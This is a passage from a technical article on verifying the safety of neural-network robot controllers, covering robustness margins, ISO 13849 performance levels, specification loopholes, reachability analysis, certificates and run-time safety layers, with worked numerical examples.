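Here *d* is the distance between the arm and the nearest hand, and *v* is the speed of the fastest-moving point on the arm. The threshold for "at rest" is two centimetres per second rather than zero, because a measured speed is rarely exactly zero.

The formula is either true or false of a recorded run, but it also has a robustness value, the margin by which it holds or fails. A comparison's margin is its distance from the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "at some moment" takes the largest. Since "if A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", the margin at time *t* is the larger of two numbers:

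margin(*t*) = max( *d*(*t*) − 0.5, best value of 0.02 − *v* between *t* and *t* + 0.3 s )

The run's robustness value is the smallest of these margins. The table shows two made-up runs with the same distances, but in run B the arm starts braking a tenth of a second later.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed in run A (m/s) | Margin in run A | Speed in run B (m/s) | Margin in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
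| 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | **−0.02** |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The hand first comes closer than 0.5 metres at 0.2 seconds, so the arm must be at rest by 0.5 seconds. In run A, the arm is at rest by then, and the robustness value is 0.02. In run B, the arm is still moving at 0.15 metres per second at the deadline, and the value is −0.02.

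That value makes run B look like a narrow failure, because the formula compares a distance with a speed. The run misses the speed threshold by 0.13 metres per second and the distance threshold by two centimetres, and its score is the larger of the two values, −0.02. The run would have passed if the hand had been two centimetres further away. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, warn that, for similar reasons, robustness values are not comparable between formulas. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by giving each rule its own scale. A contact force of 201 newtons against a limit of 200 scores 0.005, and anything from 400 newtons upwards scores 1. The upper end of each scale is a matter of judgement, so equal scores don't mean equal harm.

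Run A is also less safe than its value of 0.02 suggests, because a delay of one tenth of a second turns it into run B. Tumova and colleagues mention a second measure, temporal robustness, for how much delay a run can tolerate. Sampling can also miss a violation that occurs between samples. If distance and speed change evenly between the rows, the hand crosses the 0.5-metre line at about 0.18 seconds, and 0.3 seconds later the arm is still moving at 2.7 centimetres per second, so the continuous motion narrowly breaks the property even though the samples satisfy it. Engineers can sample faster or tighten the thresholds to allow for this.

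Even so, margins give engineers more information than a count of passes and failures. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that connects such formulas to nine robot simulators and reports the margin at every step, so engineers can distinguish a run that barely succeeded from a comfortable one. The worst margin deserves as much attention as the pass rate. Sakano and colleagues retrained a controller for a racing game under the rule that a car that leaves the track must return within 60 time steps. The share of runs that obeyed the rule rose from 8% to 99%, but the worst run was exactly as bad as before.

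### How rarely the safety function may fail

The formula defines what the stop must do, but engineers must also decide how often it may fail. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and the parallel standard IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Both use the rate of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. Lundteigen gives the following ranges.

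| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 |

An arm that works two shifts runs for about 4,000 hours a year. At level d, its stop function would fail dangerously once in 250 to 2,500 years. A company with a thousand such arms should expect up to four of these failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the arm's way before anyone notices the fault.

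According to IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, the required level depends on whether the injury would heal, whether someone is in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. For a worker who reaches towards the arm every minute and could lose a finger, the required level is d if the arm is slow enough to dodge and e if it isn't.

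These levels fit relays and valves better than neural networks. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures from the lifetimes of components, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults that self-tests detect. IFA distinguishes these failures from systematic faults, which are in the design from the start and include most software errors. A network's mistakes are systematic, since it computes the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same image, and no data sheet lists a rate for them. The standard sets rules for how developers write and test software, but DGUV notes that the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, does address it.

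A level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so it also covers how the distance is measured. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep learning to locate people and sets the robot's maximum speed accordingly. The network is then part of the safety function, and claiming level d would require showing that it almost never misses a person. Showing this by testing alone would take an impractical number of hours. Engineers can avoid the problem by using a light curtain (a row of light beams), but then the arm stops whenever anyone reaches in and breaks a beam.

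### How specifications go wrong

According to IFA, safety controls reduce risk only if engineers defined the safety function correctly from the outset. If the function is wrong, a high performance level helps little. A proof does not help either, because it takes the property as given.

A robot that never moves satisfies the formula, since its arm is always at rest. A moving robot also satisfies it in any test where no hand comes near. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such a pass vacuous and gives an algorithm that detects it in recorded runs. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts violations per triggering event, such as each grasp or release, so that a controller doesn't score better just by attempting less. In its simulated kitchens, the more successful controllers still tended to have more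 violations per event, though with only five controllers this could be chance.

Test engineers can catch vacuous passes by counting how often a hand came near. Within a shift, production staff will notice an arm that hardly moves, and they may start to bypass the function that stops it. ISO 13849 now requires designers to keep the temptation to bypass it low. The usual remedy for excessive stopping is a second property that requires progress, such as completing a handover within ten seconds when the way is clear. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) builds the balance between safety and progress into the monitor, with computer-checked proofs that the monitor prevents unsafe continuation and intervenes no more than necessary. Its developers have not yet run it on a physical robot.

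The formula has a less obvious loophole. It requires the arm to be at rest at some moment in each 0.3 seconds, but not to stay at rest, so an arm that halts for an instant four times a second would pass while it keeps moving towards the hand. A falsification tool may find this behaviour, and a controller trained to satisfy the formula may learn it. Engineers can close the loophole by writing the formula in terms of past readings, as Mensah and Kress-Gazit's monitors do: "whenever a hand has been nearer than 0.5 m for the last 0.3 s, the arm is at rest". A monitor can also evaluate this version immediately, whereas the original may need another 0.3 seconds of data. However, a noisy distance reading that briefly jumps above 0.5 m restarts the 0.3-second count.

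A missing hazard is harder to detect because a run can satisfy every property and still end in an injury or near miss. The formula covers the worker's hand, but not the face of someone who bends over the bench or a foot under a part that the gripper drops. Fan and colleagues' benchmark has no people in its scenes, so a perfect score on it is no evidence that a robot keeps its distance from a worker. Software checks only the properties it is given, so operators, maintenance staff, therapists and accident investigators need to identify the hazards that are missing.

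People who move faster than assumed can also get hurt even if the robot doesn't violate the property. A hand moving at two metres per second covers 0.6 metres in 0.3 seconds and can hit an arm that is still braking, as the formula permits. The log still records a pass, so the collision shows up only in force sensor readings or as an injury. According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), industrial systems that slow the robot as people approach typically don't monitor how fast the people move, so a wrong assumption can go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers can catch it by filming workers under time pressure before they finalise the assumed speed, and by having the monitor report any hand that exceeds that speed.

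The last error is in the distance *d*. The formula uses the true distance, but the robot has only an estimate. Huang and colleagues took object positions directly from the simulator and point out that sensors on a real robot would add noise and failures. If the estimate can be off by 0.08 metres and is 0.1 seconds old, a hand moving at 1.17 metres per second may be 0.2 metres nearer than the robot calculates. The arm should then begin stopping when the estimated distance is 0.7 metres. This correction works only for errors with a known limit. When a network fails to detect a hand, the robot has no estimate to correct, and its log will show an empty workspace. Test engineers need an independent measurement, such as one from a motion-capture system, to find such failures.

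ISO 13849 requires a review of the specification before design begins, but reading formulas is an unreliable way to do it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep a player in a simple capture-the-flag game safe and let it finish its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the specifications, so they did worst on the faulty ones, which a review is meant to find. Trained safety engineers might do better, and results from a game may not carry over to a factory. It would still be sensible to show reviewers animated runs that satisfy the formula, including the halting arm and the fast hand, and ask whether they would stand next to the machine.

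## Proving that the network and the machine stay safe together

A property such as "the arm is at rest before a hand reaches it" must hold for infinitely many starting positions of the arm and the hand. A proof covers them all by calculating with ranges instead of single values. If the calculation shows that every starting distance between 0.4 and 0.6 metres is safe, no distance in that range needs to be tested separately. The calculation must include the machine as well as the network, because the same command can be harmless for a light, slow arm and dangerous for a heavy, fast one.

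### Pushing bounds through the network

Consider a toy network that sets the speed of an arm as it approaches a worker's hand. Its input *x* is the distance in metres from the arm to a stopping line 0.2 metres in front of the hand. Its output *y* is the arm's speed towards that line in metres per second. The network has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)  
*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)  
*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

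Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call this replacement a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and most verification tools support it. Within a metre of the line, the toy network sets the speed equal to the distance, so the arm slows as it approaches. Further away, it holds the speed at 1 metre per second. Suppose engineers want to prove that the speed does not exceed 1.2 metres per second for any *x* between 0 and 2.

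The simplest method computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer:

*h*₁ lies in [0, 2]  
*x* − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so *h*₂ lies in [0, 1]  
*y* lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]

The true range of *y* is [0, 1], so the computed range is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every possible output and some impossible ones. The upper bound of 2 comes from combining *h*₁ = 2, which requires *x* = 2, with *h*₂ = 0, which requires *x* to be at most 1. Anything that holds for the computed range also holds for the true one, but here the computed range is too large to prove the property.

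A better method encloses each neuron between two straight lines that depend on *x*. In this range *h*₁ equals *x*, and *h*₂ lies above the line *x* − 1 and below the line *x*/2. This gives:

*y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1  
*y* ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0

The bounds now match the true range and prove the property. In a large network, the lines leave a small gap at many neurons, and the gaps add up from layer to layer.

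The tool can also tighten the bounds by dividing the input range into pieces and bounding the output for each piece separately. With ten pieces of 0.2 metres, even the simple method gives an upper bound of 1.2, which is just enough, but this requires ten calculations instead of one.

### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its sum along unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. Once a verification tool fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and the tool can quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But a network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of on and off neurons. Most can't occur, and good tools rule out many at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the number of checks in every case.

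Verifying a network is hard because neurons can imitate logic gates. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which is a logical "and". The formula 1 − *a* gives "not", and extra neurons can enforce that the inputs are 0 or 1. Someone could therefore encode any logic puzzle as a network and ask whether some input makes the output 1. A tool that answered every such question quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, by Mandal, Amir and colleagues, describes the verification of networks with piecewise-linear neurons as NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

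This applies to the worst case, and tools have become fast on many practical networks. An annual competition compares their speed and the size of network they can handle, most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition's properties concern only the network. Checking such properties can establish that the toy network never commands more than 1.2 metres per second, but not that the arm stops in time.

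### From network bounds to a reachable set

To include the machine, a tool alternates between the network and the equations of motion:

1. It starts with the set of states in which the machine may begin.
2. It bounds the commands that the network can output for these states.
3. It solves the equations of motion for one control period, for all of these states and commands together.
4. It checks whether the result contains an unsafe state, then uses the states at the end of the period as the new starting set.

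The union of all these sets is an over-approximation of the reachable set. In the toy example, assume the hand stays still and the network updates the speed every 0.1 seconds. After each period, the new distance is *x* − 0.1*y*. If the arm starts between 0.4 and 0.6 metres from the stopping line, the speed also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The simple method then puts the new distance between 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34 and 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 metres.

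| Periods | True range of distances (m) | Range computed with intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.15 to 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.43 |

The true range shrinks by 10% per period, while the computed range grows by 10%. After nine periods, the computed range extends four centimetres past the stopping line, which the arm never crosses. The error arises because the method pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed, although the network commands its lowest speed there. A method that tracks how speed depends on distance calculates *x* − 0.1*x* = 0.9*x* and gets the exact answer.

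Manganaris and colleagues give largely this account of how verification tools developed. Early tools represented the network's possible outputs as a box, and the errors compounded quickly. Later tools approximate the network by a polynomial with an error bound, which preserves much of the link between state and command from one control period to the next.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give one of three results for each attempted proof:

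- **Verified** means that the computed set contains no unsafe state, or lies entirely within the goal if the task is to reach one. The true set lies inside the computed one, so the property holds for every permitted start.
- **Falsified** means that the tool has found a run that breaks the property. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one fails, CORA recalculates it with rigorous bounds, because rounding errors in an ordinary simulation could have caused the apparent failure.
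- **Unknown** means that the computed set is too large to prove the property, but the tool hasn't found a run that breaks it.

An unknown result does not show whether the controller is safe. Engineers can split the starting set into smaller ones, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. The state of a seven-joint arm includes a position and a speed for each joint, or 14 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half produces 2¹⁴ = 16,384 starting sets, and each needs its own proof.

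### A cruise-control proof and its five-second horizon

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for tools that verify whole closed loops. One of its benchmarks is a car that follows another. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed. It outputs a commanded acceleration *c*. Both cars obey the same equation, in which *v* is speed, *a* is acceleration and *a*′ is the rate at which the acceleration changes:

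*a*′ = −2*a* + 2*c* − 0.0001*v*²

The actual acceleration therefore approaches the commanded one with a lag of about half a second, and the last term represents air drag. At the start, the lead car is at a position between 90 and 110 metres and travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car is at 10 to 11 metres and travels at 30 to 30.2. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the distance must stay above a limit that depends on the following car's speed:

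distance ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × own speed

CORA verified this in 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in these ranges, which no number of simulated runs could do. The other three tools in the competition also verified the benchmark, each in under three seconds.

The equations also show how little the property demands. Suppose the following car never brakes and holds 30.2 metres per second. In the worst case, it starts 79 metres behind a lead car travelling at 32 metres per second. It then needs a distance of 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 ≈ 52.3 metres. Without drag, the lead car's acceleration after *t* seconds is −2(1 − e^(−2*t*)). Integrating twice gives the distance between the cars:

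distance = 79 + 1.8*t* + *t* − *t*² − ½(1 − e^(−2*t*)) ≈ 78.5 + 2.8*t* − *t*²

The approximation is good after the first two seconds. After five seconds, the distance is 67.5 metres, or 67.0 if drag on the lead car is included. A car that never brakes therefore passes with about 15 metres to spare. Without drag, it would break the rule after 6.7 seconds:

78.5 + 2.8*t* − *t*² = 52.3, so *t* ≈ 6.7 s

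Drag slows the lead car further and brings the violation forward to about 6.6 seconds. If the following car's network always outputs zero, the car coasts and loses a little speed, and the violation comes at about 6.75 seconds. If the following car held a constant 30.2 metres per second, it would hit the lead car after about ten seconds, at a closing speed of roughly 18 metres per second.

The five-second proof is correct, but it is no evidence that the network brakes when it should. A proof of that would need a horizon (the length of time the proof covers) that extends until the danger is over. The lead car takes about 16 seconds to stop, so the proof would have to cover more than 160 control periods instead of 50, and the over-approximation could grow more. The proof would also need a better model, because in the benchmark's equations the lead car starts to reverse once it has stopped.

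A proof that covers only half a second is also too short for an arm that executes precomputed movements for up to two seconds, because the arm may still be carrying out a movement after that. Engineers can catch such weak properties with little effort by first checking a controller that does nothing. If it passes, they should extend the horizon or strengthen the property before trying to verify the network.

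### What the tools could and couldn't prove

Sasaki and colleagues applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. The table gives results for seven controllers from five of them.

| Controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown | no result |
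| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | no result |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown | no result |
| Navigation, ordinary training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified | no result |
| Navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 33 s |

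No tool was best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 starting sets and almost an hour. However, CROWN-Reach succeeded on a double pendulum where CORA did not. A company that gets an unknown result should therefore try another tool before it redesigns the controller. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after its developers had cut each starting range to a hundredth of its width. Such a proof is valid but covers only a tiny part of the intended operating domain.

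The docking benchmark remained unsolved, as in earlier years. A small spacecraft approaches a larger one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set grows without bound. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting set probably also contributes. At its nearest and fastest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. With a margin of less than 2%, even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach verified the property after its developers halved the starting velocities, which made the margin much larger.

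The verdicts hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. The most notable progress was in speed, as JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes on the double pendulum, down from 40. Four tools and a fixed set of small problems are a narrow sample of the field, but they suggest that closed-loop verification is advancing more slowly than the robots' networks are growing.

### Training a network for verification

The navigation benchmark shows how much the training method affects verification. A simple robot must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both of its networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with sets. In set-based training, each example is a small region of states, and the training adjusts the weights according to all the outputs the network can produce from that region. This discourages the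 network from reacting sharply to small differences, so the computed sets stay smaller. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and only 25 for the other.

A controller described as robust still needs a safety proof. The "more robust" double-pendulum controller violated its required property in all three tools that checked it, although that property was stricter than the one for the less robust controller.

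Mandal and colleagues made a spacecraft docking controller easier to verify by reducing its two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, switching to ReLU neurons and changing the reward to favour moving towards the target. They also simplified training by starting the spacecraft within five metres of the target instead of 150. From one starting point, the original network steered the spacecraft steadily away from the target before turning it around, while the retrained network steered it almost straight towards the target. The researchers then divided the state space into 71 regions and proved for each that either the distance or the speed decreases within 12 steps. This proves that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards its target, but not that it arrives.

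For robot arms, this kind of redesign is most attractive when a small network is enough, for example to set the arm's speed near a person. Engineers who buy a large pretrained model can't as easily choose its architecture or repeat its training.

### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set covers only a fixed period, but a robot may work beside people for years. Engineers can avoid the time limit with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state and whose properties imply that the machine stays safe. Two kinds are common.

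A **barrier function** *B* separates safe from unsafe states. It must be at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and it must not increase as the machine moves through states where *B* is close to zero. A machine that starts where *B* is at most zero therefore can't reach an unsafe state. A **Lyapunov function** *V* shows that the machine settles at a goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the machine moves.

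In the toy example, suppose any position more than 0.1 metres past the stopping line is unsafe. A suitable barrier function is *B* = −*x* − 0.05. If the arm starts at or before the line, *x* is at least 0 and *B* is at most −0.05. In the unsafe region, *x* is below −0.1 and *B* is above 0.05. When *B* is between −0.05 and 0.05, the arm has reached or passed the line, both neurons output zero, and the arm doesn't move, so *B* can't increase. These three checks prove that the arm never becomes unsafe, however long it runs, whereas the interval calculation no longer gave useful bounds on its position after nine periods. *V* = *x* is a Lyapunov function for starts before the line, since the distance keeps falling until the arm reaches it. Both proofs assume that the hand doesn't move.

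Finding a certificate for a real machine is harder, and researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier has to check them everywhere else. Mandal and colleagues trained a controller and its certificate together, used a verifier to find states that broke the conditions, and added those states to the training data until none remained. This proved that the spacecraft docks without exceeding its speed limit, on a problem where the same team's reachability methods had failed. However, the network was smaller than the one in ARCH-COMP, so the result does not solve that benchmark.

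Some certificates rest on weaker evidence. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained a motion network on demonstrations, together with barrier and Lyapunov functions. A Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints, then drew the learned shapes. They checked the barrier and Lyapunov conditions at random points and concluded, with at least 99% confidence, that at least 99% of the workspace satisfies them. The arm may pass through the remaining 1%, where the barrier could fail. The method also handles only stationary obstacles, which excludes people. Engineers can also use barrier functions at run time to correct a network's commands, but that is a different safeguard from a proof made in advance.

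### Reusing a proof about permitted actions

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present another way to prove safety without a time limit. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. Engineers use a theorem prover to show that a machine stays safe for as long as it follows the rule. They then only need to show that the network always picks a permitted action. This step involves only the network, so the tool that checks it doesn't have to track the machine's motion over time.

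Cruise control again serves as an example. In a simplified version of the rule, a car may hold its speed for the next *T* seconds only if it could still brake in time afterwards:

distance ≥ *vT* + *v*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed at which the cars are approaching each other and *B* is the strongest braking. With *v* = 10 m/s, *B* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, the car must brake if the gap is less than 11 metres. Each permitted action leaves the car in a state where full braking would still prevent a collision, so the same argument applies to every later action.

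Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the squared speed in this rule is a problem for them. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curve with straight pieces, then run an exact check on any counterexample this produces. Their tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to either verify cruise-control networks or list all the regions where they fail.

Their largest test was an aircraft collision-avoidance system with eight networks of 270 neurons each, one for each previous instruction to the pilot. When the other aircraft flies level, two of the eight are safe. In one counterexample, the instruction changes from climb to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The team also found a fault that ordinary testing had not revealed. An airship controller that performed very well on average was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it couldn't handle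 certain unlikely gusts of wind.

The VerSAILLE cruise-control proof has no time limit, unlike the one from ARCH-COMP, but it covers only a car in front that drives at constant speed, whereas in ARCH-COMP that car brakes. A network could therefore satisfy the VerSAILLE proof and still hit a car that stops suddenly. A buyer comparing two proofs should check the assumptions about the surroundings behind each one before comparing how long a period they cover.

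The original VerSAILLE proofs also assumed exact arithmetic and motors that do precisely what the network commands. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) showed in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that the safety guarantees can fail when these assumptions don't hold. In their example, a robot may drive towards a wall but not reverse, and it may choose any speed that won't make it hit the wall within the next control period. When it is almost touching the wall, the smallest excess speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because small errors can keep moving the robot forward. The rule becomes robust if the robot may also reverse.

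The cruise-control envelope had a similar flaw because it assumed the car would brake at exactly its maximum rate. The researchers revised the rule and proved that a network with 256 neurons stays safe even if the acceleration differs from the command by up to 1.0 in the model's units. Allowing for this error increased verification time from 2 minutes to 9.3 minutes. They then generated code for a low-precision chip whose rounding errors stay within the same bound. For a robot arm, allowing for imperfect motors probably matters more than allowing for rounding, because friction and load cause much larger deviations.

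### Where proofs reach their limits

None of the ARCH-COMP networks has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The palm-picking network that Mulkana and colleagues tested on people has hidden layers the same size as those of the docking controller that the tools could not verify, so it is near the limit. Its contact with a soft, moving hand is also harder to model than a spacecraft's drift. Vision-language-action models are far larger, and according to Manganaris and colleagues, current tools can hardly analyse the transformer and diffusion networks they use, though some early work exists. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but Teuber and colleagues point out that these examine only tiny parts of the input space, such as slight changes to one image.

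Camera input would be a problem even for a small network. The largest ARCH-COMP controller has 12 inputs, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. More importantly, a proof requires a description of which images the camera might deliver in each state of the world, and no equation describes every glove, shadow and reflection. Engineers can prove safety as long as the error in the hand's estimated position stays within a bound, but they need tests to support that bound and to find cases where the system misses a hand.

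The proof also depends on the assumed equations of motion. In a benchmark where a network balances a single pendulum, three tools verified the controller when it issued a new command every 0.05 seconds. Another tool, immrax, modeled the same network as reacting continuously and found a violation. To cover friction, payload and delay, engineers can add a bounded error to the equations and measure whether the real machine stays within it. A wider bound makes the proof more credible but enlarges the computed sets, so more results come back unknown.

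People are the hardest part to model. In the competition's version of aircraft collision avoidance, CORA proved one scenario safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a near collision if the pilot chose the worst. For a robot, the safest assumption is that a person may make any movement up to a maximum speed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the person as an opponent and works backwards from a collision to find every state in which that opponent could force one. In its classic form, it computes a value at each point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million values and six need a trillion, and modelling an arm and a moving person takes far more than six variables. Neural networks can approximate the calculation for larger systems, but someone then has to verify the approximation.

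Retraining a network invalidates its proof, even if the new version behaves almost identically in tests, and regardless of what a regulator requires for updated models. For small networks, a tool can repeat the proof in seconds or minutes. With VerSAILLE, engineers need to repeat only the check of the network, because the proof of the control envelope doesn't depend on the network's weights. If the new check fails, the old version can stay in service while they find out why.

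## Adding a verified safety layer around an unverified network

When engineers can't prove anything useful about a large network, they can put a safety layer between it and the motors to check its commands. The proof then covers only the layer, the arm's ability to brake and a model of how people move, so it stays valid when developers retrain the network or replace it with a much larger one.

The safety layer has to finish each check within milliseconds and needs its own measurement of where people are. Frequent stops can make a safe arm useless, so good experiments also report how much work the robot still gets done.

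### Checking a stop before every motion

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a layer for a network trained by reinforcement learning. Five times a second, the network chooses a new target position for the arm's joints. The layer plans a motion to that target and then performs the following check 250 times a second:

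1. It predicts everywhere the person could be until the arm has stopped, starting from the measured positions of the person's joints and assuming that none of them moves faster than 2 metres per second.
2. It takes the next few milliseconds of the planned motion and appends a full stop. The stop follows the same path as the motion, only slower, which makes it quick to compute.
3. It tests whether the arm could touch the predicted region at any time before it comes to rest. Capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) enclose the arm and the person's possible positions. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is smaller than the sum of their radii.
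4. If nothing overlaps, the arm executes the next few milliseconds of the motion. Otherwise it follows the last stop that the layer verified.

Suppose an arm moves towards a hand at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres to stop. To keep the numbers simple, the layer checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the hand can move at up to 1.6 metres per second. Moving for 0.1 seconds and then stopping takes 0.3 seconds, in which the arm covers 0.10 metres and the hand up to 0.48. The plan therefore passes only if the gap is larger than 0.58 metres. In the table, the hand moves towards the arm at full speed.

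| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed for a new motion (m) | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Executes the motion |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.58 | Begins the stop verified at 0.0 s |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.58 | Is at rest |

The arm stops when the hand is still two centimetres away. If the gap had been slightly smaller at the start, the first check would have failed and the arm would not have made the motion.

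How close an arm can work to people depends mainly on how hard it brakes. If *v* is the joint speed, *a* the strongest deceleration and *j* the fastest permitted change in deceleration, then:

stopping time = *v*/*a* + *a*/*j*

Thumm and Althoff's arm moves its joints at up to 2 rad/s. With the acceleration and jerk limits they use for ordinary motions (*a* = 2 rad/s², *j* = 15 rad/s³), stopping from that speed would take 1.13 seconds, and a person could move 2.3 metres in that time. For emergency stops they use the joints' physical limits (*a* = 10 rad/s², *j* = 400 rad/s³), which reduces the stopping time to 0.225 seconds and the distance a person could move to 0.45 metres.

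### Why the arm stays safe from one step to the next

The safety argument is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. The induction step assumes that the layer holds a verified stop at some moment. If the next plan passes the check, the arm executes the motion, and the layer then holds the stop at the end of that plan. If the plan fails, the arm follows the stop the layer already holds, which is still safe because the layer checked it against everywhere the person could go until the arm is at rest. In both cases the arm has a verified way to stop at the next moment, so it has one for as long as it runs.

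Teuber and colleagues' proof for cruise control uses similar reasoning, but they show in advance that the network follows the rule. Here the layer enforces the rule on each command, so the rule holds even if the network outputs random numbers.

The argument depends on four assumptions: the sensors locate every person within a known error and delay, nobody moves faster than a set maximum speed, the arm follows its planned path closely enough, and an arm at rest is harmless. The maximum speed is not fully settled. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume 1.6 metres per second, while the 2022 layer uses 2, although both cite the same standard. At the higher speed, a person could move nine centimetres farther during a 0.225-second stop.

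### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function keeps the machine safe by limiting how fast it may use up its safety margin. It is the run-time counterpart of the barrier functions used in proofs, usually with the opposite sign, so that positive values are safe. Suppose the arm must stay 0.4 metres from a hand that is now 1.0 metre away. The margin *h* is:

*h* = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 m

The layer allows the margin to shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. With a decay rate of 2 per second, the condition is:

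rate of change of *h* ≥ −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 m/s

If the hand is still, the arm may approach it at up to 1.2 metres per second. The permitted speed falls as the margin shrinks, and the margin never quite reaches zero. When the network's command violates the condition, the layer calculates the closest command that satisfies it.

If the hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm retreats at speed *r*, the condition becomes:

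−1.6 + *r* ≥ −1.2, so *r* ≥ 0.4 m/s

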